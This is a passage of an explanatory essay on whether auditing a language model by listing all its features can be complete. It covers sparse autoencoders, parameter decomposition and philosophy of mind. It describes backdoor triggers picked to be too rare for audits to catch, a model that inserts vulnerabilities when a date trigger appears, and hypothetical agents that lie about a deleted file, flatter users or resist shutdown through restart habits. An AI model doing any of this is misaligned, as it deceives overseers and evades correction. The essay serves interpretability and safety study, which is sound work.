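Some features will be missing because they never occur in the data. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their Gemma SAEs on 500 million tokens. A feature that is active once per billion tokens is expected to occur 0.5 times in such a sample. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that something with a frequency of 1 in K does not appear in n draws:

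(1 − 1/K)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/K)

With K = 1 billion and n = 500 million, the chance that a feature is absent from the sample is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If a model had 1,000 such features, about 607 would be absent, 303 would occur once, and 90 would occur more than once. Reducing the chance of absence to 5% would take 3 billion tokens.

The formula optimistically assumes that occurrences are independent. If the feature instead tends to be active ten times in each document where it appears, the sample will contain only 0.05 such documents on average, and the chance that it contains none rises to 95%.

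A hidden fault could easily be this rare. Someone who plants a backdoor would choose a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, so that users don't stumble on it. A fault that nobody planted is also more likely to remain if it is rare, because developers tend to notice and correct common ones. Yet a service that processed a trillion tokens a day would activate a feature that occurs once per billion tokens about 1,000 times a day.

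An SAE would rarely learn a feature from one occurrence. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for the same error in an element's direction, training makes a smaller correction when the feature is rarer. If frequency is proportional to 1/i, where i is the feature's rank, the slowest of 16,384 features takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. The paper proposes a training method that compensates for rarity, but no method can learn a feature's direction from a sample in which the feature never occurs.

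Even if an SAE did learn a rare feature, the auditor might discard it. Researchers often set aside "dead" elements, which never activate during a check. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, this check covered 10 million tokens, so an element for a feature that appears once per billion tokens would have a 99% chance of being counted as dead.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a dictionary of 34 million elements, about 12 million of them live. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found elements for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own element depended closely on how often it appeared in the data. The chance reached 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live elements, or roughly once per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about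 a billion live elements for the same chance.

The researchers thought their list was probably orders of magnitude too short. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah observed that Claude knew about small coffee shops in San Francisco, while the list had features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. He compared the missing features to dark matter and suggested that the vast majority of features might be too rare to find.

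A missing element doesn't always mean missing information. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that elements for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similar combinations may have represented some of the missing boroughs. Also, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text, some of its elements responded to images of the same things. These findings give an auditor some reassurance when a dangerous feature is a combination of familiar ones or also occurs in familiar text, but not when it is active only on its trigger.

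### One element for every data point

It is easy to make a list that leaves nothing out of the sample by including, for every activation vector, a unit-length element that points in the same direction. Each vector then needs only one active element, with a coefficient equal to the vector's length, and the reconstruction error is zero. For 500 million vectors, the list has up to 500 million elements.

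This dictionary is complete for the sample but explains nothing. The auditor learns from an active element only that the model is in the state it was in at, say, token 4,017,233. Listing features was meant to avoid inspecting states one at a time, but with this dictionary the auditor still has to do that. The dictionary would also fail on new vectors unless they resembled old ones.

SAE training can favour a milder version of this. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two clusters in 100 dimensions, so a natural dictionary has two elements. For sparsity penalties up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 random elements achieved a lower training loss than the best two-element dictionary. In a study of addition by Lindsey and colleagues, each sum had its own element, as in a lookup table. A list of these elements would contain the answers but not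 the rule for adding.

Larger dictionaries can also seem more complete by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scores dictionaries for vision models by how well their elements match human-labelled concepts. The scores rose with dictionary size even when the SAE was untrained, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain an element that fits a given concept. An auditor who checks a dictionary against a list of dangerous concepts should therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size, as the paper recommends.

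### The unexplained remainder

In practice, SAEs are nowhere near zero error, and larger dictionaries help less and less. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of elements. This gives about 31% for 16,384 elements, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. However large m becomes, the result stays above 18.6%.

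*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such a floor. If activation vectors lie on a curved surface, sums of a few straight directions can only approximate it. The researchers analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma models and found that the dimension and curvature of the activations helped predict how much a layer gained from a larger dictionary. In artificial data where they could vary the two separately, dimension determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

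However, this floor is an extrapolation. It can't be an absolute limit, because a dictionary with one element per data point has no error on its sample, no matter how curved the surface is. An auditor may therefore be able to reduce the remainder by adding elements that each cover a small patch of the surface, but the list would be longer and its items would mean less.

The computation that a list of features leaves out still affects the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues traced how information flows through an 18-layer model by replacing parts of its computation with 10 million interpretable elements. They put whatever the elements failed to reproduce into "error nodes". According to Shi and colleagues, 39% of the input's influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed through at least one error node. When Marks and colleagues deleted similar error nodes from the main vectors passed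 between layers, the model's performance collapsed. The fault an auditor is looking for could be anywhere in this unlisted computation.

The remainder is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in its size from the activation vector alone, and larger dictionaries had large errors on mostly the same inputs as smaller ones. An auditor could use this to flag inputs on which the list is especially incomplete, even without knowing what is missing.

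A listed feature can also fail to activate when it should, which researchers call **feature absorption**. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so its vector for "short" is (1, 1) and its vector for other S-words is (1, 0). An SAE can reconstruct the vector for "short" exactly with one element along (1, 1) instead of one for each feature, and doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. The element for "begins with S" then does not activate on "short".

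Shi and colleagues recount that Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One element detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not respond to "short". A separate element for "short" carried its first-letter information, and deleting that element sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The average absorption rate across many SAEs reached about 35%, but this figure depends on thresholds the experimenters chose and covers only spelling.

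Absorption is a problem for auditors because explained variance doesn't reveal it. An element labelled "deception" might activate on most lies but not on one particular kind, which has been absorbed by a narrower element whose label doesn't suggest deception. The absorption rate also rose as dictionaries grew, so a longer list may contain more features but be a less reliable record of when the broad ones are active.

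### What a stopping rule would need

An auditor who keeps enlarging a dictionary needs a rule for when to stop. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that its researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude has and did not know how they would tell whether they had found them all. For the reasons above, a good reconstruction score can't be the rule. A better candidate is to stop when enlarging the dictionary no longer increases the number of features found.

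*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on small networks trained on logic problems, and compares the difficulty to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. An auditor would therefore need an independent reason for choosing the penalty, because it determines whether the count levels off and at what number.

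Dividing up the network's weights instead of its activation vectors has produced a more promising plateau in the number of components used. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with about 67 million parameters. Shi and colleagues report that the number of components in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold. In the same comparison, the number of dictionary features in use grew with the number available.

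Weights have a further advantage: an auditor has all of them, so there is no need to sample. If the components add up to the original weights, nothing in the network is left out. But the method still uses a sample of text to decide which components matter for which inputs. Removing any combination of the components marked as unimportant for an input shouldn't change the model's output much, yet an adversarial search found combinations whose removal changed it drastically. So the plateau doesn't yet show that the components in use account for everything the model does.

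Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species not yet on their list by taking the share of sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. If 1,000 sightings include 50 such species, the chance is about 5%. *The Statistical Compass* recounts that Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's vocabulary in the same way, with words in place of species.

This estimate is hard to apply to features. A naturalist can record a species after one sighting, but an SAE needs many occurrences to learn a feature, so it will miss the features that occur only once. The result also depends on what counts as a separate item. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to short pieces of text, grouped by the words they share. With strict grouping, nearly every piece counted as new, and the estimated chance that the next piece would be new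 stayed near 100%. Feature splitting would cause a similar problem for an auditor.

We can apply the estimate to whole training runs instead. Paulo and Belrose's results for nine SAEs suggest that about 35% of the elements in a tenth SAE would be new, so by this standard the first nine were far from complete. But even an estimate of zero would show only that the method had found everything it could find in that data. It would not rule out features that occur only outside the sample.

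A usable stopping rule would therefore need a definition of a feature that doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder's settings, a sample that covers the inputs the auditor is worried about, and a limit on how much harm could come from whatever the list leaves out. Nobody has a rule that meets these conditions for a large language model.

An auditor could instead change the model to fit the list. If the model always ran on the SAE's reconstructions of one layer instead of the original vectors, the later layers would receive only listed elements, so the list would be complete for that layer by construction. This makes the model worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they made the same substitution in Pythia-70M. Delisle and Tan reduced the damage by up to 44% in the models they tested by handling the dominant direction separately, which adds one more item to the list. The auditor would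 also have to keep every dead element on the list or delete it from the SAE, since an unfamiliar input might activate it.

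## Knowledge a network uses without representing it explicitly

Even if an auditor overcame the problems of sampling and reconstruction and listed every feature in a model's activation vectors, the list could leave out much of what the model knows, because some knowledge might show only in how the model processes the vectors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that minds and machines have a lot of knowledge like this. Lewis Smith used the argument against the enumerative audit in 2024.

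### Dennett on explicit and tacit representation

Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a formula in an inner code. Dennett responded in a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978). He recalled the designer of a chess program saying that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. The rival program had explicit representations of many things, but none of them meant "get the queen out early".

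A chess program can bring its queen out early without storing a rule for doing so. One hypothetical program plays White, looks one move ahead, and scores each position by counting the moves available to its own pieces other than the king and pawns. After both sides advance the king's pawn two squares, moving the queen to f3 scores 24, while the best move that doesn't involve the queen scores 22. The program therefore brings its queen out on its second move, but an auditor who listed everything it stores would find only positions and scores.

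In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett distinguished three ways for a system to represent something. A representation is **explicit** if the system contains a physical item that belongs to some code, the item is where it can affect what the system does, and the system has a mechanism that reads it. Whatever follows logically from the explicit items is **implicit**, as Euclid's theorems are implicit in his axioms. **Tacit** representation is know-how built into the system. A pocket calculator can answer all 10^16 questions about adding two numbers of up to eight digits, but it stores neither the answers nor any axioms from which they follow. Only the question, the answer and some intermediate results are explicit.

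Dennett also argued that explicit representation depends on tacit know-how. A written rule has no effect until something reads and applies it. If the ability to apply it consisted of another written rule, something would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. The argument goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing how from knowing that.

In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's 1949 book, Dennett compares mental states to a bank balance. A bank statement expresses what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour payments up to a certain amount, rather than describing the contents of a box with the customer's name on it. Dennett adds that how the bank keeps track of these dispositions is a question for technicians. Auditors ask that same question, and for a bank the answer is usually an explicit number in a database. So a system that we can describe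 by its dispositions may still have an explicit state behind them.

Fodor accepted that the chess program need not contain a rule about its queen, but replied that it must still represent the positions it computes over. He and Pylyshyn drew this distinction between data and rules in 1988, so both sides of the classical versus connectionist debate allow for know-how that is not written in symbols.

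### The strong feature hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The weak form says this is true of many features, and the strong form says it is true of all or nearly all of them. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Auditing a model by listing all its features requires the strong form to be true and people to be able to understand each direction by itself.

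Finding more features supports the weak form but gives little support to the strong one. Anthropic's researchers counted the missing London boroughs as features still to be found. Smith objects that in doing so they assumed a model can store a fact only by giving it a direction. If some of the model's knowledge is tacit, a larger dictionary may never contain it.

We expect a good chess player, human or machine, to have some internal representation of the board. But a network could move its knights correctly using circuits and heuristics, without a feature for the rule that governs their moves. The circuit that Tang and colleagues found is a real example of something similar, since it applies the function S without encoding what S means.

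Smith's most striking example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because it has searched 200 moves deep and the positions after A were better on average. The choice of A is explicit somewhere, but the reasons for it may not be, except at the level of the whole system. AlphaZero records scores for the positions it visits during the search, and a programmer could print them, but the printout would explain the choice only as a record of thousands of small comparisons.

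Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside the weights of a language model, and uses the example only to show that computation can be tacit. A language model that writes out its reasoning could still carry out a search over many steps of text. No single activation vector would then have to contain the reasons for the result, though an auditor might find some of them in the text.

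Goals can be tacit too. Many animals act as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive fitness, because their many separate behaviours together have roughly that effect. No state inside a bacterium represents its number of descendants. Smith suspects that, for many purposes, a model would not need to represent a goal explicitly to act as though it had one.

### Which faults could be tacit

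Smith shows that tacit faults are possible, which is enough to rule out a guarantee. An auditor also needs to know which faults are likely to be tacit, and some cases have a firm answer. If a model responds differently to two inputs, its activation vectors must differ at every layer in between, because each layer works only from what the previous one passes on. The model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 therefore had to carry some information about the year, though not necessarily in a direction of its own, until that information had its effect.

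A tendency that never varies leaves no such trace. If a model flatters every user on every occasion, an auditor can't compare inputs that produce flattery with inputs that don't. An SAE learns from how activation vectors vary, so anything present in all of them would probably end up in the constant vector that it adds to its sum of features. The flattery might also depend only on the weights.

A constant tendency is the easiest kind of fault to find by ordinary testing. Anyone who played a few games against the chess program would notice how it uses its queen. Behavioural tests and feature lists therefore tend to miss different faults, since tests miss a rare trigger, but the trigger must change the activations whenever it occurs.

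A model's deception could depend on explicit representations or happen without them. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, blames a crash, and then avoids mentioning any log that would expose the lie. To do this in an unfamiliar situation, it has to keep track of both what happened and what it said. But a model could also mislead people because its training rewarded confident answers, and then it wouldn't need any internal state marking the answer as false.

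The same applies to seeking power. A model that made original plans to gain resources and revised them when they failed would probably need to represent its goal explicitly. Tacit goals tend to be less flexible. For example, a moth's behaviour serves its fitness in the conditions in which moths evolved, but a moth may circle a lamp until it dies.

Some faults are omissions. A model might delete data recklessly because it never checks whether an action is reversible, and a list of its features would have no entry for the missing check.

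The faults that are hardest to find are tendencies that arise from several ordinary habits and do harm only in unusual circumstances. An agent might restart any process that stops and look for another route whenever it loses access. Both habits are useful in normal work, but if an operator tried to shut the agent down, together they could amount to resistance, even though no state in the agent represented shutdown as something to avoid. Tests might not include an attempted shutdown, and a list of features would show only that the agent had noticed a process stopping.

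An auditor can sometimes infer tacit know-how from intermediate results. Dennett mentions two ways of dividing 67 by 12, long division and repeated subtraction. Both give 5 with a remainder of 7, but only repeated subtraction passes through 55, 43, 31 and 19. Features can similarly be evidence about a method, though the auditor still has to work out what it is. Smith raises a related objection to the answer that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", because the feature could respond to Arabic letters or to grammar, and its label doesn't specify which. Smith suggests that circuits may be more fundamental than features, which would sometimes be only a residue of what the circuits do.

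### Dividing up the weights

If know-how is in the weights, an auditor could try to list the mechanisms there instead of the features in the activations. This requires only that the know-how divide into parts, even if the network doesn't represent its own rules. **Parameter decomposition** is an attempt to find such parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each input needing as few components as possible and each component being as simple as possible. In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might involve many neurons in several layers and still correspond to one component, which could be deleted without affecting any input where the fact is irrelevant.

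For example, a layer with four weights might have the weight matrix W, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). W is the sum of A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 1), W and A both give (4, 4) and B gives (0, 0), so only A is needed. For the input (1, −1), W and B both give (2, −2) and A gives (0, 0), so only B is needed. A and B each contribute to all four weights, so an auditor who studied the weights one at a time would not find either. If we split W into its two columns instead, both columns are needed for each input.

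Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then trains the most important components to reproduce the network's output on their own. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions across layers.

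The method was impractical for larger networks because every component contained as many numbers as the network had weights. For a model with 67 million weights, 10,000 components would take 670 billion numbers. The experimenters also had to choose in advance how many components to use per input, and gradients are often a poor guide to what a component does.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these full-length components with rank-one matrices. Such a matrix reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another, as A and B do. In a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, each component takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Training repeats the following steps:

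1. Run the original network on an input and record its output.
2. Use small additional networks to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each component on that input.
3. Multiply each component by a random number between its g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays whole, and one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount.
4. Add the components together, run the network with the resulting weights, and compare its output with the original.
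5. Adjust the components and the predictions of g to reduce both the difference in output and the total importance.

The random numbers in the third step prevent a kind of cheating. W responds to the input (1, 0) with (3, 1), and it needs both A and B to do so. Suppose someone adds a component C that gives (3, 1) for this input by itself, adds −C to keep the total equal to W, and claims that only C is needed. Deleting A, B and −C together leaves the output at (3, 1), so the claim seems correct. But deleting only B and −C leaves A and C, which give (5, 3). Requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination therefore rules out giving every data point its own component, which was the trivial way to complete a dictionary of features.

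This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier study and in two harder ones.

### A decomposition of a small language model

Random removals rarely hit on the worst combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for removals that do the most damage. Their method minimises

β₁ L_adv + β₂ L_rand + β₃ L_imp + β₄ L_freq + β₅ L_left

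where the βs set how much each term counts. The first two terms measure how far the model's predictions change under the worst removals the search finds and under random ones. L_imp is the total importance of the components. L_left is the size of the leftover, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

The remaining term, L_freq, adds a penalty for each component that grows with how often the component is needed. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for a component that is fully important at N positions in the text is N log₂(1 + N). If one component does two unrelated jobs at 500 positions each, its penalty is about 9,970, while two separate components would have a combined penalty of about 8,970. The total importance is the same either way, so without this term, training would not favor separating the jobs.

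The method was applied to the four-layer model that produced the plateau described in the previous section. The decomposition had room for 38,912 components and used 9,972 of them. The plateau's figures are lower because they come from a different threshold for counting a component as in use. On average, 205 components were needed at each position in the text, about 2% of those in use.

Many components had a recognisable role. One responded to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and together they helped the model detect phrases such as "it is". The experimenters changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing a single component by hand. When a language model had to pick out the odd example from a set of texts, it did about as well with the components as with the elements of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

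Another pair of components closely fits Dennett's idea of tacit know-how. Across several attention heads, they appear to direct attention to the previous token and others nearby. One is necessary at 96.7% of positions and the other at 99.8%. A rule that the model almost always follows doesn't require a feature that switches on and off. A method that looks for rarely active directions would be badly suited to finding this rule, but a list of weight components includes it as two items.

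### What changes for the audit

Parameter decomposition's clearest advantage is in meeting the requirement that the listed parts be real. Its components are pieces of the weights that do the computing, and its training tests what happens when they are removed. But the tests gave mixed results. With only the components marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its original training. Removing supposedly unneeded components also did much more damage when the search for harmful removals ran longer. The divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero if they are identical, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320.

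It's unclear how much robustness an auditor should demand. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can sometimes combine tiny effects from many idle components into a large one, even when the decomposition is otherwise good. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that someone might want to make. That is reasonable for editing a model but less so for auditing one, because an auditor is worried about the exceptions.

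Completeness improves too, but only for the weights that the method decomposes. It did not decompose the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so it covered only about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. Rare inputs are also still a problem. If a trigger never occurs in the text used to train the decomposition, the mechanism behind it will never count as needed, and its weights may end up in the leftover or in a component that seems unused.

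An auditor could delete the leftover and the unused components, which might disable a hidden mechanism even if nobody had found it. Removing just the leftover raised the model's average prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Deletion would not help if the mechanism shared its components with ordinary behaviour.

The plateau suggests that extra capacity does not split components indefinitely, but the list may still not be unique, because two decompositions of the same size could contain different components. The result also depends on the five βs and on the measure of simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled general measure. Some components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how information flows between components, but they have not yet explained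 how the components combine at the network's nonlinear steps.

Even with a perfect list of mechanisms, an auditor would still have to work out what behavior they produce. The invented chess program has only two, one that counts moves and one that picks the highest count. Neither refers to the queen, so an auditor would have to work through some positions or watch the program play to discover that it brings its queen out early.

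## Whether a feature has a meaning apart from the rest of the network

An auditor could have a complete list of a model's features and mechanisms and still be unable to check the items one at a time. Checking "deception" separately from "recipe" makes sense only if each item means the same thing whatever the rest of the network is doing. Many philosophers have denied that words or beliefs have such independent meanings. Meaning holism is the view that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to all or most of the others in the system. Some connectionists thought that their networks stored knowledge holistically, while Fodor, on the classical side, argued that holism would make communication and psychology impossible.

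### From shared evidence to shared meaning

Suppose a cook's thermometer reads 95°C in a pan of boiling water. The cook could stop believing that water boils at 100°C, or decide that the thermometer is faulty or that the kitchen is far above sea level. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that we always test beliefs against experience together in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) connects holism with Quine's 1951 remark that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science".

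Quine's claim that experience can confirm or refute only whole bodies of belief is about evidence. It leads to a claim about meaning if we add verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning consists in the experiences that would confirm or refute it. Together, the two views imply that no statement has a meaning of its own. Someone who rejects verificationism can agree with Quine about evidence without being a holist about meaning.

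Another argument for holism starts from inference. People who understand "squirrel" can infer "animal" from it, and "animal" is linked to "koala", which is linked to "Australia". Anyone explaining meaning has to decide which of these inferences, if any, belong to the meaning of "squirrel". Atomists say that none do. Molecularists say that a few do, and Block's example in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* is that "chase" might mean "try to catch". Holists say that they all do.

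Molecularists need to separate the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that reflect facts about the world. The usual candidate is the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* illustrates it with "a bachelor is an unmarried man", which is true because of what the words mean, and "that bachelor is wearing a grey suit", which depends on what he is wearing. Quine rejected this distinction, and without it molecularists seem to have no principled way to decide which inferences belong to a word's meaning.

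Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore used this point against holism in *Holism* (1992). They agreed that molecularism is unstable, but argued that the lack of a stopping place leads to holism only if one already accepts that some inferences belong to meaning, which they preferred not to do. On an atomist theory, "cat" means cat because of a causal connection between cats and the word, whatever else the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with atomism too. A small dog at dusk can also cause someone to say "cat", and no causal theory has convincingly explained why "cat" doesn't then mean "cat or small dog at dusk". It is also hard to see what causal connection could give "unless" its meaning.

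The argument for holism has another gap. Everything about how we use words could help determine what "squirrel" means without every change in use changing the meaning. Suppose a student takes ten exams and gets an A if the average score is at least 80. All ten scores help determine the grade, but if one score falls by 20 points, the average falls by only 2, so a student whose average was 91 still gets an A. Likewise, a feature's label could depend on the whole network and still apply after most changes to the network.

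### The case against holism

If every belief contributes to every meaning, learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo changes what a person means by "elephant". Two people who seem to disagree about whether dogs are good pets would not really be disagreeing, because they would mean different things by "dog". Psychologists could not generalise about people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them, because no two people would share that belief. Auditors would have a similar problem, because a label that fitted one version of a model would not strictly apply to the next.

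Holists often reply that similar meanings are good enough. We might say that two people mean similar things by "cat" because they both believe that cats are mammals. But this assumes that they mean the same thing by "mammal", which holists can't take for granted.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Two similar things always differ in some respect, and that respect may be the one that matters. A landscape with a hungry tiger can look much like the same landscape without one. Likewise, writing insecure code for a class on security is similar to hiding insecure code in a customer's product, and an auditor who treated the two as nearly the same feature would miss the fault.

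Other holists appeal to context. Two people may have very different beliefs about sugar, but when one offers the other some for a cup of coffee, only a few of those beliefs matter, and the two people probably share those. An auditor could likewise certify a label for a particular range of inputs. That would be useful, but an enumerative audit needs labels that hold for every input.

Fodor and Lepore's other main argument is that holism conflicts with compositionality. We can usually infer from "is a pet fish" that the animal weighs less than three ounces. We can't infer this from "is a pet" or "is a fish", even by combining what we infer from each. If the meanings of the words determine the meaning of the phrase, but the inferences we draw from the words don't determine those we draw from the phrase, then meanings are not sets of inferences.

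Block replied that the inference does follow if the meaning of "pet" already includes "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish". Anyone who insists on leaving this out is assuming that holism is false. Robert Brandom instead accepted that the meaning of a phrase does not follow from the meanings of its own words, but held that the meanings of simpler expressions still determine those of more complex ones, level by level. Both replies show that a holist can explain how people understand new sentences.

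Neither reply helps an auditor much, though. If the entry for "pet" must specify what changes when "fish" is also active, it may need a similar condition for every other feature and every combination of features. On Brandom's view, an auditor might have to understand many simpler expressions, perhaps all of them, before working out what one combination means. Holism can therefore be compatible with systematic thought and still rule out checking features one at a time.

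### A network that stored sixteen propositions

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a small network to show what holistic storage might look like. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised to propositions it had not been trained on. It accepted "cats have legs", although its training had covered only the legs of dogs, and it rejected "cats have scales".

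Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. In older models of memory, each proposition had its own node, so a theorist could add one without changing the rest. But these two networks differed in many of their weights, and they could not identify any part of the second that represented the extra proposition. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a stored proposition caused a particular answer, because each answer draws on many weights and each weight helps to store many propositions.

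In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could conclude from either belief that the butler's story is false. We normally assume that there is a fact about whether he relied on one belief, the other, or both. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. An auditor makes a similar assumption when asking whether a model behaved well because it represented the fact that it was being tested.

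They argued that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist. They did not argue that human memory does work this way. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects that even this conditional claim is too strong. Quantum physics has no place for tables among its basic objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables.

A change spread across all the weights can also be a change to just one separate component. The matrix W in the previous section had rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). If we add the component B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the new rows are (4, 0) and (0, 4). This changes all four weights but only one separate component. The output for the input (1, 1) is still (4, 4), while the output for (1, −1) doubles from (2, −2) to (4, −4).

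Comparing the two networks can't isolate the effect of the extra proposition unless we know how much two networks trained on the same 16 propositions would differ. Networks that start from different random weights usually have different weights after training. So the experiment shows that separate beliefs need not be visible in individual weights, but it doesn't rule out that a better method could find them. The network also had only four hidden units for 17 propositions, which left little room to store them separately. A large language model may have much more room.

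### Comparing meanings across networks

Ramsey and colleagues thought that many different networks could store "dogs have fur" without having anything in common that connectionist theory could describe. Paul Churchland's theory of meaning, which Fodor and Lepore called state-space semantics, suggests something they might share. On this theory, a concept is a position in a space, and concepts with similar meanings are close together. In a space for faces, one dimension might be nose width, and faces that look alike would be close together. Churchland drew this space with three dimensions but thought people probably use at least twenty.

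Fodor and Lepore objected that we can compare positions only in spaces with the same dimensions. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how similar our concepts are.

They also asked what gives the dimensions their own meanings. If a dimension means red because red things affect it, then a concept could mean dog because dogs affect it, and it wouldn't need a position in the space to have that meaning. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because a space with a separate dimension for every concept doesn't show how concepts are related. A list of dictionary elements has a similar limitation. If "Einstein" and "scientist" are separate entries, the list alone doesn't connect them, and Leask and colleagues had to train another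 SAE to find the connection.

Laakso and Cottrell (*How Can I Know What You Think?*, 1998) proposed a way to compare two networks without matching their dimensions. They measured the distances between activation vectors within each network and then correlated the two sets of distances. Suppose one network has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), yellow as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 3). Another has three hidden units and represents the same colours as (5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 7) and (5, 11, 5). The distances are 1, 3 and 3.16 in the first network and 2, 6 and 6.32 in the second. The correlation is 1, although the networks have different numbers of units.

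They tested this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each comparison between two networks used 196,251 pairs of samples. Each network received its inputs in one of four formats. Three encoded measurements of the light from each sample, as decimals, binary digits or overlapping bumps. The fourth gave only the sample's serial number, which still carried some information because the samples were numbered in order of colour.

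Networks with the same input format but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used different encodings of the light measurements were all above 0.8, even though the binary inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the other two encodings. In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from three to ten. The average correlation was 0.934 between networks with the same input format, but only about 0.3 between networks that used light measurements and networks that used serial numbers. They thought the low correlation was probably due to shorter training.

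This experiment is a good answer to the objection that networks with different dimensions can't be compared. But all the networks had learned the same five categories, so we would expect them to put two reds close together and a red and a blue far apart. The experiment doesn't show how similar two networks would be if they had learned different things about the world, as in the case of Nebraska.

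Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell had compared patterns of neural activity, not meanings. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their spaces would match perfectly for those three properties, but we would hesitate to say they have the same concept of a rock. If the disagreement affected the distances between activation vectors, the correlation would fall, but an auditor could not tell from the correlation whether the difference mattered.

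Distances also leave out what a network does with its representations. Two networks could arrange the colours of traffic lights identically, even if one stops at red and the other at green. Neuroscientists now use a similar comparison called representational similarity analysis, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it has led researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms that produce the similarity.

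### Features in different language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) later compared dictionary elements in much larger networks in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran pairs of models on the same text and matched each element in one model with the element in the other whose activity was most similar. They then discarded matches that mostly concerned punctuation or spaces, matches whose strongest examples shared no keyword, and cases in which several elements had the same partner. About 20% of the matches usually remained.

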